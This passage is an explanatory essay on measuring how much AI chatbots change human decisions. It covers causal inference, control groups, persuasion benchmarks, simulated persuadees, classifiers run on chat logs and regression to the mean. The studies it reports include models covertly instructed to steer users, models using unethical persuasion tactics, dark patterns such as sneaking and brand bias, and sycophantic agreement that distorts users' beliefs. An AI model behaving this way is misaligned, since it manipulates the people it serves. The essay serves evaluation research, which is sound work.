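# Measuring how much an AI system actually changes human decisions

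## What it means for an AI system to change a decision

An AI system changes a decision when a person believes, chooses or does something that they would not have believed, chosen or done if the system had been absent or had pursued a different aim. Estimating that difference is a problem in causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with causes and effects, and most of the methods come from medicine and economics. Most of the evidence concerns chatbots, which people now consult about ordinary decisions, from what to buy to how to vote. These chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to write replies to whatever a user types.

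Suppose Ana has £5,000 to save and two savings plans to choose from. Plan A pays a fixed rate, while plan B has paid more on average but can lose money. She describes her situation to a chatbot, the chatbot recommends A, and she opens A. She may have been about to open A anyway, in which case the chatbot didn't change her decision. If she had opened B instead, the chatbot could still have influenced her, because a pushy recommendation could have put her off A when she was leaning towards it. Her final choice alone therefore doesn't show whether the chatbot influenced her, or in which direction.

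### Two outcomes, only one of them observed

The outcome Y is 1 if Ana opens plan A and 0 if she opens plan B. Her two potential outcomes are Y(1), her decision with the chatbot, and Y(0), her decision without it. The effect of the chatbot on Ana is Y(1) − Y(0). With two plans, there are four possible pairs of potential outcomes, and so four kinds of saver.

| Kind of saver | Y(1), with the chatbot | Y(0), without it | Effect |
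|---|---|---|---|
| Opens A either way | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Opens A only after the chat | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Opens A only without the chat | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Opens B either way | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ana chatted and opened A, so she belongs in one of the top two rows, but we can't tell which from what she did. Her Y(0) is the counterfactual, and nobody can observe it once she has had the conversation. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) calls this difficulty the "fundamental problem of causal inference", the name Paul Holland gave it in 1986.

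Asking Ana which plan she preferred before the chat does not reveal what she would have chosen without the chatbot. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives the example of a headache that persists until the sufferer takes an aspirin and then goes away. It might have gone away by then anyway. The textbook therefore treats the person before and the person after as two separate units, each with one potential outcome missing. Ana's earlier preference could stand in for her Y(0) only if it would have stayed the same without the chatbot, and no data on Ana can show whether it would have.

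What researchers can recover is an average. Take a large group of savers and toss a coin for each one, heads for the chatbot and tails for no chatbot. The coin has no connection with how cautious the savers are, how much they know about money, or which plan they would have opened if left alone. The savers without the chatbot (the control group, or baseline) will therefore open A about as often as the chatbot group would have done without it. In symbols, with Z = 1 for heads and Z = 0 for tails, and E for an average:

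E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

The left side contains only things that researchers can observe. The right side is the average treatment effect, the quantity they want, and they estimate it with the difference in group means.

Assigning treatment by coin toss matters because the treated and untreated groups may otherwise differ from the start. The same textbook simulates 500 patients and a treatment that lowers their outcome by about 0.5 on average. A perfect doctor, who knows how each patient will respond, treats only those it won't harm, and the treated patients' average outcome is 2.17 higher than that of the untreated. The treatment looks beneficial because, in this simulation, the patients who gain from it would have done well anyway. When a doctor tosses a coin instead, the difference is −0.55, close to the true average effect. Savers who seek out a chatbot also select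 themselves, so simply comparing users with non-users can mislead in the same way.

The average effect doesn't show how many people's decisions changed. If 60% of savers open A with the chatbot and 50% without it, the average effect is 10 percentage points (pp, the difference between two percentages). The chatbot could have moved one saver in ten towards A and left the rest alone. It could also have moved 50% of savers towards A and 40% away from it, so that nine in ten decided differently because of it. Randomisation can't distinguish these cases, because we still observe only one of the two outcomes for each saver.

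The argument also assumes that one saver's decision does not depend on whether another saver got the chatbot, and that "the chatbot" is one definite thing. The second assumption is harder to satisfy with AI than with a pill. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 experts who had run studies, nearly all randomised, of how AI affects people's performance. One had seen a model start refusing more requests, under the same name, while his team was still planning its experiment. If such an update happens during a three-month trial, the trial estimates the effect of a changing product.

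### Reading a confidence interval

Any trial has a limited number of participants, so its estimate comes with a margin of error, usually given as a 95% confidence interval. A narrower interval means a more precise estimate. If researchers could repeat a study very many times, and all their assumptions held, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings, points out that this does not mean a particular published interval has a 95% chance of containing it. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* reviewed 55 studies of such misreadings and found them common even among people with advanced statistical training.

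Results from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) show two ways to misread intervals. The study followed up with people who had earlier talked with an AI or a human persuader. The AI's remaining effect on opinion was 1.9 pp (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' was 0.4 pp (interval −1.1 to 1.9). The humans may still have had a lasting effect even though their interval includes zero, because a true effect of 1.5 pp would also fit the data. The two effects can also differ even though their intervals overlap. Checking this requires estimating the difference directly, and that comparison put the AI 1.5 pp ahead (interval 0.5 to 2.4).

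### The effect of having the AI and the effect of its aim

So far the comparison has been between a chatbot and no chatbot. We can also compare a chatbot that promotes A with one that promotes B, and people often mistake the answer to one comparison for the answer to the other.

Suppose a bank randomly assigns 3,000 savers to three groups of 1,000. In the group without a chatbot, 50% open account A. That share is 65% in the group whose chatbot promotes account A and 36% in the group whose chatbot promotes account B.

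| Comparison | Calculation | Effect on the share opening A |
|---|---|---|
| Presence: either chatbot against none | (65 + 36) / 2 − 50 | +0.5 pp |
| Aim: promoting A against promoting B | 65 − 36 | +29 pp |

Both estimates have a margin of roughly 4 pp either way. An analyst who pooled the two chatbots would correctly report that access to a chatbot made no detectable difference to the share opening A, because the two chatbots' effects cancel out. The A-promoting chatbot has a presence effect of +15 pp and the B-promoting one −14 pp. The 29 pp gap between them is the effect of aim, which is how far whoever writes the chatbot's instructions can shift the share. A presence effect is therefore always specific to a chatbot with a particular aim or mixture of aims.

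In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), frequent readers chose an e-book to receive from a catalogue in which a randomly selected fifth of the titles were marked as sponsored. Readers who ignored the promotion would therefore choose a sponsored title about 20% of the time. With an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored titles near the top, 22.4% chose one. With a chatbot that showed sponsored titles first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did, a difference of 4.4 pp that was not statistically significant. When the same chatbot was instructed to persuade, the share rose by 34.4 pp to 61.2%. The search page also promoted books, so it is not quite a baseline without influence, but comparing it with the neutral chatbot helps separate the effect of the chat interface from the effect of the instruction to persuade.

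Some experiments measure how an AI system's slant changes decisions, but not how having the system at all changes them. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave 299 Americans a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, now a very old model, and asked them to divide a city budget, among other tasks. Democrats who talked with the conservative version cut education's share by 5.7 points on average. Every participant had a chatbot, so the experiment can't show the effect of having one. The neutral group can't stand in for a group without a chatbot, because its members also moved in a liberal direction on topics that liberals usually support.

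A system's steering power is how far it can move decisions towards whatever it promotes. A measurement of steering power means little without a stated baseline. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed said of control groups that "it's always relative to something".

### Beliefs, intentions and actions

After the chat, Ana might have a higher opinion of plan A, say she intends to open it, or move the money. Each is a legitimate outcome to measure, but an effect on one does not guarantee an effect on the next.

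*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants, measured belief and behaviour separately. In one task, which resembles Ana's case, participants divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. They then either chatted with a model secretly instructed to favour one fund or read cards that favoured the same fund, and divided the sum again. Next, the researchers offered them a talk with a financial adviser about their strategy, which tested commitment in principle, and then a chance to stake a small real bonus on it. In this finance task, the groups differed in their beliefs and in whether they staked money, but not detectably in whether they accepted the talk with an adviser. In the health task, which concerned food supplements, they differed only in their beliefs. If the study had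 measured only opinions, it would have found an effect in both tasks and missed the difference in behaviour between them.

### Persuasion, manipulation and advice

Akbulut and colleagues use "persuasion" broadly to mean any influence directed at changing what someone believes or does. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons that the other person can examine, while manipulation bypasses or impairs that examination. Advice, in the ordinary sense, serves the goal of the person who asks for it. A good adviser wants that person to end up with the option that suits them, whichever it is.

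The border between manipulation and other kinds of influence is not sharp. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) objects that any definition requiring hidden influence leaves out nagging and guilt trips, which are hard to overlook but which most people would call manipulative. The entry sorts the main rival accounts into those that define manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and finds no agreement among philosophers. It also treats what counts as manipulation and when manipulation is wrong as separate questions.

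An average treatment effect can't be used to tell how a chatbot changed people's decisions or whether the change was bad for them. Suppose one chatbot raises plan A's share by 15 percentage points by setting out both plans' fees accurately, and another does it by inventing a deadline. The measured effect would be the same in both trials. Somebody would have to read the conversations to tell the chatbots apart, and would have to know whether A suited the people who moved to it to say whether the change was bad. Ana can end up in the better plan because of a false deadline, or in the worse one because of an honest argument. For this reason, the DeepMind team separates the harm of the process from the harm of the outcome. It calls its measure of changed minds "persuasive efficacy" because the change may come from honest or manipulative messages.

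### Propensity, efficacy and exposure

An AI system's total influence depends on three quantities. Propensity is how often the system tries to influence or manipulate people, whether or not the attempt works. Efficacy is how much the interaction changes people's beliefs or actions. Exposure is whether, and how much, people encounter the attempt.

A high value on one measure does not imply a high value on another. In the public policy task of Akbulut and colleagues, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative cue, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, when its instructions called for such cues, compared with 8.8% when the instructions gave it only a covert goal. Participants' beliefs and commitments did not differ significantly between those two conditions. Counting manipulative cues is therefore a poor way to estimate how many people's minds a model changes.

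Exposure is easy to overlook in experiments because experimenters pay people to chat. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) borrow from political science the point that a voter has to receive a message before accepting or rejecting it. They ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered a dollar for a conversation with a political chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (under 1%) had a conversation in which they made at least two statements. If each conversation had the lasting effect of about 5 percentage points that the team had measured in a survey experiment, the advertisement would have persuaded roughly four people. Getting people to chat is not a problem for a bank whose customers already use its chatbot.

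The number of decisions changed is roughly the number of people, times the share exposed, times the share of conversations in which the model makes an attempt, times the average effect of an attempt. If a bank has a million customers, 20% consult its chatbot, the chatbot promotes option A in 10% of those conversations, and each attempt raises the chance of choosing A by an average of 15 percentage points, A has a net gain of about 3,000 customers. This assumes that the effect measured in the trial is the same for people who use the system in practice. Chen and colleagues had some reason to doubt this, because their paid survey participants seemed more persuadable or more willing to engage than the people who came through the advertisement.

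Five problems can make an estimate of the effect misleading. The control group may be a poor baseline, because its decisions differ from what the other participants would have decided without the AI, or with an AI that had a different aim. People whom researchers select for an extreme first answer tend to give a more moderate one the next time even if nothing has influenced them, and this regression to the mean can be mistaken for persuasion. A small average effect may hide a large effect on a minority. The effect may fade, as it did in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, where the AI's effect fell from 12.9 percentage points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 later. The effect may also spread to beliefs that nobody was trying to change, or to people who never used the system, as when Ana recommends plan A to a brother who is in the control group.

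## Tests that never observe a changed decision

Many published scores for AI influence come from tests that never compare a person's decision with what it would have been without the AI. In these tests, raters judge how persuasive a text seems, a program counts manipulative replies, one model tries to persuade another, or a classifier sorts stored conversations. Such tests can teach researchers a good deal about models, but their scores are misleading when read as a number of changed minds.

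### Ratings of how persuasive a text seems

The simplest procedure is to show people a message and ask how persuasive they find it. Their average answer is the message's score, and a developer can compare a model's scores with those of human writers. These scores measure raters' opinions of a text rather than whether it changed their minds, and the raters are often guessing how somebody else would react.

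According to Chen and colleagues, OpenAI relied mainly on ratings of this kind in 2024, when it classed political persuasion as a "medium risk" for its model o1. They call relying on such ratings a common error in research on political communication, and cite earlier work that found perceived and actual effectiveness rarely correlate. OpenAI could therefore have greatly overestimated or underestimated the danger.

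A message's ratings may not match its effect on decisions. Suppose a bank tests two messages promoting savings plan A. One is a warm testimonial that raters who already like plan A score highly, though it contains nothing that would persuade an undecided saver. The other is a dull table of fees that gets poor ratings but persuades savers who hadn't known that plan B charged more. If ratings and effects are uncorrelated, choosing the best-rated message works no better than choosing one at random. Even if they were perfectly correlated, ratings would only rank the messages. Converting a rating of 5 out of 7 into a number of savers who switch plans would still require an experiment.

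OpenAI has since removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, the company's procedure for tracking dangerous capabilities. The original version made persuasion one of four risk categories graded from low to critical. Under the new criteria in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a tracked risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement which of these criteria persuasion failed to meet. It said it would deal with persuasion through its published rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse, none of which measures how persuasive a model is.

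Some outsiders objected, including the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. His *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* said that including persuasion was one of the best things about the first version, and that other companies' frameworks lacked it. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* does list harmful manipulation as one of four risk tiers, alongside cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The tracked categories in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, are still biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

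### Benchmarks of model behaviour

A benchmark gives a model a fixed set of prompts and scores the replies, so it measures propensity. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models, all now old, for "dark patterns", a web design term for tricks that steer users against their own intentions. Its 660 prompts, written with help from language models, were meant to provoke six such patterns. One is brand bias, as when a Meta model ranks Meta's Llama above other chatbots. Another is "sneaking", in which the model changes the meaning of a text that the user only asked it to rephrase. Three annotator models judged all 9,240 replies. On average, they found dark patterns in 48% of replies, with rates ranging from 13% for sycophancy (shading the truth to reinforce the user's views) to 79% for sneaking.

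The 48% comes from prompts that the team designed to bring the behaviour out, so the rate at which chatbots manipulate users in ordinary conversation could be much lower. The average also depends on which categories the benchmark includes. One category, harmful generation, covers replies such as a story that somebody could use as misinformation, which need not influence the user. GPT-4o has a higher overall rate than Gemini 1.5 Flash (55% against 53%), but a lower one when that category is left out (50% against 57%). Most models also scored high on "user retention", which covers chatbots that present themselves as friends, but the benchmark had no real users, so it could not measure whether this behaviour kept anyone using the chatbot.

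In *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested longer conversations. Their benchmark, PersuSafety, has 472 unethical tasks, such as running a financial scam, and 100 ethically neutral ones. Human annotators record whether the model refuses an unethical task. If the model goes ahead, it talks for up to 15 turns with another model, GPT-4o, which plays the persuadee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then scores the persuader's use of 15 unethical tactics, from 0 for absent to 2 for clearly present.

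Of the eight persuaders, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best at refusing, but it used unethical tactics heavily in the tasks it accepted. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model's refusals don't predict its tactics. The comparison between models is weaker than it looks, because each model's tactic score covers only the tasks it accepted. A model that refuses often is therefore scored on a smaller and different set of tasks from one that accepts nearly everything. Comparing the models only on tasks that all eight accepted would remove this problem.

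PersuSafety is more reliable when it compares a model with itself. Researchers can run one model on the same task with and without some piece of information, which they can't do with a person. In the neutral tasks, telling Claude 3.5 Sonnet about the persuadee's weak points raised its score for manipulative emotional appeals from 1.29 to 1.77. This is good evidence about what makes a model more manipulative, but not about whether the appeals would work on anyone, since Google DeepMind's study found that more manipulative cues did not mean more changed minds.

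### Simulated persuadees

Some evaluations do score whether persuasion succeeds, but they use a language model in place of the person being persuaded. Liu and colleagues gave their simulated persuadees different personalities, and all four persuaders they compared did worst against the one described as resilient. This result is weak evidence about resilient people because the researchers had instructed the model to resist.

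Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) puts a model in a "yellow zone", which calls for stronger safeguards, if more than 60% of its attempts at persuasion succeed. The lab recruited 8,913 people, who each discussed three topics, such as nuclear energy or a ban on disposable plastics, with a model and rated their agreement from 1 to 10 before and after. The model posed as a helpful assistant while trying to move them towards the opposite side of the scale, and a shift of even one point in that direction counted as a success. Some of the success rates behind the warning come from simulations, in which the lab repeated the exercise with OpenAI's o4-mini as the "voter" and gave it starting opinions distributed like those of the human participants.

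| Persuading model | Success with people | Success with o4-mini as voter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 63.1% | 93.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.3% | 88.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 57.4% | 85.6% |
| o4-mini | 54.3% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.1% | 87.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 47.2% | 61.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 47.2% | 66.4% |
| GPT-4o | 43.5% | 89.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 41.1% | 49.1% |

One of these nine models crosses the 60% line with people, compared with seven with the simulated voter. Shanghai AI Lab accepts that language models are easier to persuade and can't directly replace people, but it sees similar trends in the two columns and suggests researchers might correct for the difference. The table gives that idea only modest support. The gap between the columns is 0.4 percentage points for o4-mini and 46 for GPT-4o, so no single correction would fit both. GPT-4o ranks second from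 the bottom with people but second from the top with the simulated voter. Across the nine models, the rank correlation between the columns is only about 0.5.

Even the human column doesn't measure an effect, because the experiment had no control group. People who answer the same question twice often give slightly different answers. Here the target was always on the far side of the scale, so any change by somebody who started at 1 counted as a success. A 60% success rate would mean an effect of 20 percentage points if 40% of people would have drifted towards the target without persuasion, but only 5 points if 55% would have. The lab didn't measure this drift, so nobody can tell how much persuasion the warning line represents.

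The lab also reports average shifts of 2.05 points for people and 2.78 for simulated voters, but these can't be net averages over every conversation. Qwen 2.5 72B moved 41% of people towards its target, about 28% away from it and the rest not at all. Shifts split this way can't have both the mean of 1.83 and the standard deviation of 1.42 that the lab reports for this model. The averages probably leave out conversations that didn't move people towards the target, or ignore the direction of the shift.

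A further experiment in the same evaluation has a better design. In it, o4-mini votes for or against ballot measures, and a random draw decides which side the persuader argues for. A voter who ignored the persuader would still end up on its side about half the time, which provides a baseline. Let p₁ be the share voting in favour when the persuader argues in favour, and p₀ the share voting in favour when it argues against. If the draw is even, the success rate S is the average of p₁ and 1 − p₀, and therefore

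p₁ − p₀ = 2S − 1

The left side is the effect of aim. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest success rate, 56.8%, which corresponds to an effect of 13.6 percentage points. The Chinese model QwQ-32B had the highest, 97.2%, which corresponds to 94.4 points. So this experiment measures steering power against a stated baseline, but only steering power over o4-mini.

Experiments on simulated voters need a control group as much as experiments on people do. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) studied how AI agents themselves are persuaded, not how well they stand in for people, and included a baseline condition with no persuasion tactic. In that condition, three small models changed their stated position, and kept the new one after eight unrelated exchanges, in 33%, 52% and 87% of trials. The highest rate was for Llama 3.1 8B. The five tactics tested on that model produced lasting changes in 66% to 81%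 of trials. Without the baseline, those rates would look like strong persuasion, but all of them are below the 87% seen with no tactic.

To find out whether simulated people can replace real ones, researchers would have to run the same randomised experiment on both, with matching control groups, and compare the two treatment effects. A simulation could be wrong about how often people change their answers and still be right about how much the AI adds to that rate. The Shanghai figures compare raw success rates, so they can't show whether the simulated treatment effect is right.

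### Classifying real conversations

Chat logs come from people making real decisions. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, during one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. To protect privacy, the team used models to read the conversations. A small model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for what the team calls disempowerment potential. This is the risk that a conversation distorts someone's beliefs about reality, replaces their value judgments with the AI's, or leads them to act against their own values.

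Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. An example would be a chatbot that confirms a user's delusion about a government plot. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

These rates depend heavily on the classifier. In a check against human labels, over 95% of its ratings fell within one severity level of the human rating. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since the classifier could rate a conversation severe when a person had called it moderate and still pass. Errors also matter more when severe cases are rare. If the classifier wrongly marked just one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would make up about two thirds of a 0.076% rate.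 Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

A high rating means only that a conversation could have done harm. To find cases where it did, the team looked for evidence in the conversations, such as a user sending a message that Claude had drafted and then writing "it wasn't me". They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. They think the true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets following the AI's advice may never come back to say so, and someone with a false belief may never notice.

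That argument applies to how often such episodes happen, but not to how many Claude caused. Claude most often risked distorting beliefs through sycophantic agreement with what users already thought. A man who arrived convinced that his colleagues were spying on him might have confronted them anyway, and a woman who regrets a break-up message Claude wrote might have sent one of her own and regretted that too. The number of decisions Claude changed could be higher or lower than the number of episodes, and the logs contain no comparison group to show which.

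The same gap affects the study's other findings. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, which may mean that people like being agreed with. But nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. In a separate sample of over 500,000 user-rated conversations, the share with disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, about when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The team doesn't attribute the rise to these models, because it was gradual and the kind of person who leaves feedback may have changed. A shift towards riskier topics can't fully explain the rise, since the rate also rose within those topics.

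Anthropic could learn more by randomly assigning users to two versions of Claude and running the same classifier on both sets of conversations. The difference between the two sets of results would be a treatment effect on what happens in the chat. To learn what people did afterwards, researchers would still have to follow them beyond a single conversation, which this study's privacy rules prevented.

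### The case for testing without people

The best argument for these methods is that some experiments on people would be wrong. No ethics board should let a model try to talk a lonely pensioner out of her savings as a test. In PersuSafety, language models played both the scammer and the victim, so Liu and colleagues could study such cases without exposing anyone to them. They acknowledge that real people may respond differently and call for later studies with human participants under strict ethical rules. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes benchmarks on mental health, a similarly delicate subject, in which the users are adversarial simulations.

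Benchmarks are also faster and cheaper than human trials. When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, it said it was improving models more often and needed automated tests that could keep up. A trial with thousands of paid participants may take months, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. A benchmark can run on every new version with the same prompts, and a sudden jump in the score is a good reason to pay for a human experiment. A low score can be useful too, because a model that reliably refuses to run a scam won't change anyone's decision by running one, however persuasive it might have been.

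Chat logs have a different advantage, their size. If 0.076% of conversations have severe potential to distort beliefs, an experiment with 10,000 ordinary conversations would contain about eight of them, too few to study in detail. A sample of 1.5 million would contain more than a thousand.

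## Before-and-after measurements and regression to the mean

In the simplest experiment with real people, researchers ask for their view, let them talk with an AI, and ask again. If Ana rates plan A at 80 out of 100 before a chat and at 70 afterwards, the researchers attribute the 10-point fall to the chatbot. Shanghai AI Lab measured its human participants this way. The design is cheap and gives a result for every person, but researchers have to use the first answer as the counterfactual, which is the answer the person would have given the second time without the chat.

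In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), participants stated a belief before and after seeing an AI's response, and in 22.1% of cases they didn't change it. Some of the other 77.9% of answers would have changed anyway, so we can't attribute all of those changes to the AI. If the changes that would have happened anyway were equally likely to go up or down, they would cancel out in an average, but not when researchers select people based on their first answer.

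### Why extreme answers drift back

A person's answer on a given day combines a settled view with passing influences, such as mood or a careless reading of the question. Suppose the average score is 50 and we pick everyone who scored 80. Some of them have a settled view above 80 and happened to score below it, but more have a settled view below 80 and happened to score above it, because views closer to the average are more common. When we ask again, the passing influences no longer tend to raise this group's scores, so its average falls.

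The size of the fall depends on the correlation between the two scores. Let X₁ and X₂ be the first and second scores, both with mean m and standard deviation s. Let r be their correlation when nothing influences anyone between the two measurements. Then r is 1 if everyone keeps the same score, and 0 if the first score doesn't help predict the second.

1. The best straight-line prediction of X₂ goes through the point where both scores equal m. For a first score of x, it is therefore m + b(x − m), where b is the slope.
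2. The slope of such a line is the covariance of the two scores divided by the variance of the first, which is s².
3. A correlation is a covariance divided by both standard deviations, so the covariance here is r × s × s, or rs².
4. Dividing rs² by s² leaves b = r, and therefore

E[X₂ | X₁ = x] = m + r(x − m)

If the mean is 50 and the correlation between first and second scores is r = 0.8, a person who first scores 80 has an expected second score of 50 + 0.8 × 30 = 74, a fall of 6 points even if the AI had no influence. With r = 0.95, the expected second score is 78.5. The formula is exact if the two scores follow a joint bell curve, and otherwise a good approximation if their relationship is close to a straight line.

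Bland (2017), in *Errors of Measurement*, illustrates regression to the mean with 185 students whose pulse two classmates measured during the same lesson. The average was about 73 beats per minute. Students whose first reading was between 55 and 65 averaged 66.2 on the second, although nothing had been done to raise their pulse. Students whose second reading was between 55 and 65 had also averaged higher on the first, at 65, which no treatment between the readings could have caused.

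Regression to the mean is smaller when people are retested after a few minutes than after several weeks. After a few minutes, people remember their answer and tend to repeat it, so the correlation r between the two measurements is close to 1. Weeks later, they have forgotten their answer and may be in a different mood, so r is lower and scores drift further toward the mean. A false effect can therefore grow over time and look like strengthening persuasion.

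In a whole population, the people who drift down balance those who drift up, but a study that recruits only strong believers leaves out those who would have drifted up. *Regression to the mean* (2005), a guide for epidemiologists, states in its abstract that the problem is most noticeable when researchers follow up only people they selected by a baseline value.

Regression to the mean also affects counts of "flips" across the midpoint of the scale, which Google DeepMind uses in some of its manipulation tests. Many people start just above the midpoint, and a small chance change is enough to move them below it. If scores follow a bell curve centred on 50 and the AI has no influence, the share of people starting above 50 who end up below it is arccos(r)/π, where r is the correlation between the before and after scores.

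| Retest correlation | Expected second score after a first score of 80 | Share of those above 50 who flip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 78.5 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 74 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 65 | 33% |

### Choosing the control group by the same rule

Researchers can remove this bias without knowing m or r by selecting the participants first and then randomly assigning some of them to a control group. If the chatbot has an effect of τ, the expected second score is m + r(x − m) + τ in the chatbot group and m + r(x − m) in the control group. Subtracting the control group's score from the chatbot group's leaves τ. If savers who start at 80 fall to 68 after talking to a chatbot, and the control group falls from 80 to 74, the chatbot lowered scores by 6 points rather than 12.

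*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) used this design to test whether AI can talk people out of conspiracy theories. In the second experiment, participants described a theory they found convincing and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The analysis included only people who rated it at 50 or more, which would be a serious flaw in a study without a control group. Some participants then talked with a version of GPT-5.2 that argued against the theory, and others talked with the model about an unrelated subject, such as cats and dogs. Belief fell by 14.6 points in the first group and 1.4 points in the control group. Among people who started above the midpoint, 23.1% of the first group ended below it, compared with 1.5% of the control group.

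Regression was small here partly because the second rating came straight after the conversation, and partly because the selection was milder than it sounds. People's ratings drift towards the average of the group they were selected from, and everyone in this group had just described a theory they believed. Only about one in nine of them rated their theory below 50. A before-and-after estimate would have been nearly right, but nobody could have known that without the control group.

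Randomised groups may still start from slightly different averages by chance. Subtracting each person's first score from the second doesn't solve this, because the group that starts higher will also tend to fall further. Bland recommends analysis of covariance, which compares the groups' second scores while adjusting for the first. In *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on training people to work with AI, simple change scores suggested that the training had shifted participants' beliefs. After adjustment for a low starting point, none of the effects was significant, and recovery from that low start was the likelier explanation for the change.

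### The moral values study

A control group helps less when its members' drifts cancel out but the treated group's don't. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate eight scenarios from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promotes a relative who does her job badly. After each rating, the participant talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the scenario again. The chatbot tried to change the rating in four of the conversations and discussed something neutral in the other four. Two weeks later, 47 participants rated all the scenarios a third time.

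The chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5, for strictness if it was below 5, and in a random direction if it was exactly 5.

| Type of conversation | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral subject (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

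Teng and colleagues conclude that the conversations changed moral judgments and that the effect grew over the two weeks. But under their rule, regression to the mean always looks like successful persuasion, because high ratings drift down and low ones drift up. The neutral conversations covered scenarios with both high and low first ratings, so the average rating for those scenarios could stay the same even if every extreme rating moved toward the middle.

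Research on conformity had the same problem a decade earlier. In a popular type of experiment, people rate faces, learn that a group supposedly gave higher or lower ratings, and rate the faces again. *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology* (Yu and Chen, 2015) listed these experiments among notable cases where researchers could mistake regression for influence. *Assessing and correcting for regression toward the mean in deviance-induced social conformity* (Schnuerch, Schnuerch and Gibbons, 2015) then added a control group and found that regression explained part of the apparent conformity and social influence explained the rest. *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children* dealt with the bias by comparing only faces with similar first ratings in both conditions.

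Teng and colleagues also tried to rule out regression to the mean by splitting the neutral conversations according to whether the first rating was above or below 5. From the first rating to the second, ratings of scenarios the chatbot had argued about moved significantly more than ratings of neutral scenarios on the same side of the scale (p = 0.045 for leniency and p = 0.008 for strictness). This is reasonable evidence of an immediate effect.

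The evidence for a lasting effect is much weaker. Two weeks later, the high first ratings of neutral scenarios had fallen significantly (p = 0.005), which the team attributes to regression to the mean. The ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same over those two weeks. The gap between the two sets was therefore closing, although Teng and colleagues take the stable ratings as a sign that the persuasion lasted. A test of lasting persuasion would compare the change from first to third rating in both sets of scenarios, and neither of the team's two tests does that.

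By a rough calculation, regression to the mean alone could explain the fall in the average rating from 7.48 to the 6.81 the team observed after two weeks. If ratings drift towards 5.58, the neutral scenarios' first average, a fall of that size requires a retest correlation of 0.65, which isn't implausible for a single question over that time. The shift towards strictness is harder to explain this way. Regression alone would raise the average from 3.19 to 4.44 within minutes only if the correlation were below 0.5, which is very low for people who have just given their first answer.

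The subgroups are also small, with roughly 19 to 49 people in each comparison. In a paired comparison of 19 people, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference only if it is about 0.7 standard deviations or larger. So the controls may have drifted over the five minutes even though the team found no significant drift.

The team could have avoided this problem by choosing the direction at random for every scenario, as it did for ratings of exactly 5. High and low first ratings would then have been equally common in both directions, and the difference between the two directions would have been the effect of the chatbot's aim.

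### The best of many

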